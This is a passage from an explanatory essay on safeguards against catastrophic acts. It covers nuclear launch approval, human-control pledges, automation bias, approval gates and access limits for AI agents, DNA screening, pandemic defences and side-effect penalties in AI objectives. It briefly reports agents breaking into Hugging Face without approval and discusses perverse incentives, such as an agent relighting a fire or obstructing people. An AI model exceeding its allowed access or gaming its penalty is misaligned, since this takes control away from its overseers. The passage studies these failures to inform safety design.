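Requiring a second person's approval reduces the risk only to the extent that they judge independently. If a leader has a 1% chance of ordering an unjustified strike in a crisis, and a second official would wrongly approve one such order in five, the chance of an unjustified strike falls to 0.2%. If the official owes their job to the leader and has heard the same briefing, they might approve four in five, and the chance would fall only to 0.8%.

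The drawback is that an attack could kill one of the two or cut them off from each other. Most proposals therefore cover only first use, where a country chooses when to act and can usually spare an hour for a meeting. These proposals would not have helped in the false alarms, when a president would have believed he was retaliating.

### The pledges on human control

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This rules out full automation, but it is a much weaker safeguard than requiring a second person's approval, because control by one person satisfies it.

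By June 2025, just over half of the nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they would keep human control over nuclear weapons use (SIPRI, 2025). By July 2026, seven of the nine had done so, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Israel and North Korea had not, and North Korean law provides for an automatic strike.

| State | What it has stated |
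|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" to inform and carry out the president's decisions (reaffirmed May 2026) |
| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing a decision (2022) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role (2026) |
| China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) |
| India | Decisions "will remain under human control" (February 2026) |
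| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The Chinese statement covers only the decision, while the American, British and French ones also cover the information that leads to it. Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle.

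States that accept the principle have also resisted making it a general demand. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a text demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems (United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it, as did Israel and North Korea.

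India repeated in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to launch. The joint statement from Shenzhen the following month does not mention AI or human control (full text in Global Times, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Perry World House observed that month that governments find it easy to disavow a machine that launches weapons on its own but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

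There may still be time to reach a firmer agreement. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work. Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. It would be hard to verify, however, because inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can determine what a command system's software does.

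### What the person in the loop controls

Under an American definition from 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but doesn't have to approve what it does. Both definitions are about the last step, and by then AI may already have determined which sensor readings are treated as missiles and which responses a president sees.

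AI could make missile warnings more reliable. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software under development in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. Other software could look for signs of a broken sensor, and might have caught the faulty chip of 1980. Agahi adds that a system may detect a launch correctly and still lack the political context needed to judge whether it is an attack.

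People also tend to trust a machine's judgement over their own, which researchers call *automation bias*. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and an officer would reject nine out of ten of these alarms if he judged them for himself. A false alarm would then get past him on one day in 10,000. If he instead accepts four out of five alarms without question and judges only the rest for himself, a false alarm gets past him on about one day in 1,220, so his review adds very little protection.

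A list of options can limit a leader less visibly. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure menus that leave out creative solutions. If the software ranked options by the chance of winning tonight, a president who cared about the next century could choose the top one without seeing its effect on next year's harvest.

The pledges also cover only nuclear use. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI forecasts could encourage governments to attack an enemy's launchers before the enemy fires. It reports that one company's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. The article is not evidence that anyone plans such a strike. But a person could order one with conventional missiles, based on a wrong forecast, without breaking any pledge about human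 control of nuclear weapons.

Human control would be more meaningful if officers could see the original sensor data, had time to check it, and had a list of options that included waiting and its likely results. The Irregular Warfare Center similarly concludes from Petrov's case that governments should protect the time between an alert and the response, and warns that military AI is shortening it. Kimball proposes technical "firebreaks" to stop AI from taking actions that lead towards nuclear use, along with independent audits and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. De-alerting would make most of these measures easier because it would give people more time to check a machine's work.

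### Approval and access for AI systems

Companies can require human approval before their AI systems do anything that is hard to undo, such as deleting records or starting laboratory equipment. Requiring approval for every action would be too expensive. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each check takes two minutes, the company would need about 42 full-time reviewers. If only 1% of the actions need approval, one person can check them in under three and a half hours.

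Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which actions belong in that 1%, and a reviewer who has approved ninety harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. Approval also can't stop actions that are never submitted for review. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and nobody approved the attack.

Limits on access help because they don't rely on the AI system to ask permission before acting. A system with no connection to a laboratory can't start an experiment there, whatever the time horizon of its goals. These limits also make the system less useful, since people have to order supplies and run equipment themselves. Companies can reduce this drawback by giving access for one task at a time and withdrawing it afterwards.

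### Screening and laboratory oversight

Scientists can order custom DNA from companies that synthesise it. In *synthesis screening*, the company compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. An industry consortium has promoted these checks since 2009. Screening is inexpensive for most orders, but a company that received 100,000 orders a year and flagged 1% of them would have to examine 1,000 by hand.

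Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented. The argument for screening is that it reduces the number of people who could carry one out, and so the chance that someone does.

Governments have been moving from guidance towards legal duties to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A 2024 American framework asked federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, and a presidential order in May 2025 called for a revised version with better enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal requirement, and in early 2026 American senators from both parties introduced a bill with a similar aim.

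Laboratory oversight limits access to pathogens at a later stage. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States required laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to register, and people who handle those pathogens to pass security checks. These rules address the risk from insiders. Committees that review experiments also add delay and a second opinion.

Beatrice Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that American oversight rules had made research on the regulated pathogens two to five times as expensive per published paper. Some of that research leads to vaccines, so overly strict rules can weaken defences against the same diseases. Rules matched to the danger, such as the American ban on funding for mirror organisms, cost less because few people need to do the research they restrict.

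### Stopping the effects afterwards

A hotline can prevent the reactions that cause much of the harm from a brief act, though it can't recall a missile. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not take the flights for an intervention in the Arab-Israeli war.

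Hotlines cost very little, but they work only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A leader may also suspect that the caller is lying, especially if missiles are already in the air.

Defences against a pandemic have more time to work, because most cases come weeks or months after the release. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered children an extra vaccine dose before any doctor had reported a paralysed patient. No cases of paralysis followed, though this doesn't prove that the campaign prevented any.

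Protective equipment works against a new disease before anyone has a vaccine. Suppose a mask halves both what the wearer breathes out and what he breathes in. If a share w of people wear one and everyone mixes evenly, the reproduction number becomes

R × (1 − w/2)²

If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, that number falls to about 1.5 when 60% of people wear masks. It falls below 1, the level at which an outbreak shrinks, only if about 85% wear them. Better masks would lower that share, but governments have to buy them before an outbreak and replace them as they age.

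Vaccines can end an epidemic that other measures only slow. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year. The first widely tested vaccine received approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Several governments and vaccine funders now aim to cut that to 100 days.

How much a faster vaccine helps depends on how well other measures slow the spread before it arrives. If they hold R at 1.2 and each generation takes five days, one case leads to about 38 new cases per generation after 100 days and about 140,000 after 326 days. At an R of 2, there would be about a million new cases per generation after 100 days, so even the faster vaccine would come late.

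Unlike most nuclear safeguards, these defences are useful even if nobody ever attacks, because they also work against natural diseases and laboratory accidents. A government can therefore pay for them without first settling how likely a deliberate release is. They do little to deter a myopic attacker, though, because most of the cases they prevent would occur beyond his time horizon.

### Objectives that penalise side effects

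An AI system's designers can also change what it aims at. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), proposes a penalty for closing off possibilities. It compares the world after an act with a *baseline*, which is roughly what the world would have been like without the act:

penalty = (1/n) × Σ max(b(s) − a(s), 0)

Here n is the number of states the world could be in, and Σ sums over every state s. b(s) measures how easily the agent could reach state s from the baseline, and a(s) measures how easily it could do so after the act. Both run from 0 (impossible) to 1 (easy). The penalty counts only losses, so opening up new possibilities does not increase it.

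Take the agent that chose act B because it brought 11 today, compared with 10 from act A. Let there be five possible states, all of them reachable from the baseline and after A. B makes three of them unreachable for good. Its penalty is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.6

If the designers subtract ten times the penalty from the reward, B is worth 11 − 6 = 5 and A is still worth 10, so the agent picks A. Any multiplier above about 1.7 would be enough.

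The agent receives this penalty today, although B's losses begin on day 91, so the penalty can restrain an agent whose goal horizon ends well before then. But whoever calculates the penalty must be able to foresee that B will make those states unreachable, which still requires a long planning horizon.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), uses a set of other goals in place of states. The more an act changes how well the agent could pursue those goals, for better or worse, the larger the penalty. Penalizing gains as well as losses discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need. A follow-up study the same year tested the method in a simulated world of moving patterns, where the agent caused fewer side effects and still did its task well.

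Both methods need a baseline, and each obvious choice can give the agent a bad incentive. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make. A household robot would then have a reason to stop the family from eating the food in the fridge, because eating it can't be undone.

The baseline could instead be the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Suppose the agent earns a reward for putting out a forest fire. The forest would have burnt without it, so if a penalty applies to every difference from the baseline, the agent could reduce its penalty by relighting the fire after collecting its reward. Under the formula above, it would have no incentive to do this, but it would also incur no penalty if it burnt the forest down later for some other reason.

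A third choice, which both research groups favoured, is to compare each act with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the reason to relight the fire. However, the effects of earlier acts then become part of the baseline. A system that opened a dam's floodgates an hour ago is not penalised for leaving them open, so the designers have to penalise it for the whole flood when it opens them. Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline, as it would be for a system driving a car.

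The size of the penalty is also hard to set. Nearly every useful act makes something impossible, so a very large multiplier would leave the agent doing nothing, while a small one might not outweigh a large reward. The formula also gives every state the same weight unless the designers decide which ones matter more. Researchers have tested these methods mainly in small simulated worlds, where the results of an act are much easier to predict than the spread of a disease. A system that forecast effects only within the estate at Maillebois would have calculated almost no penalty for infecting two rabbits.
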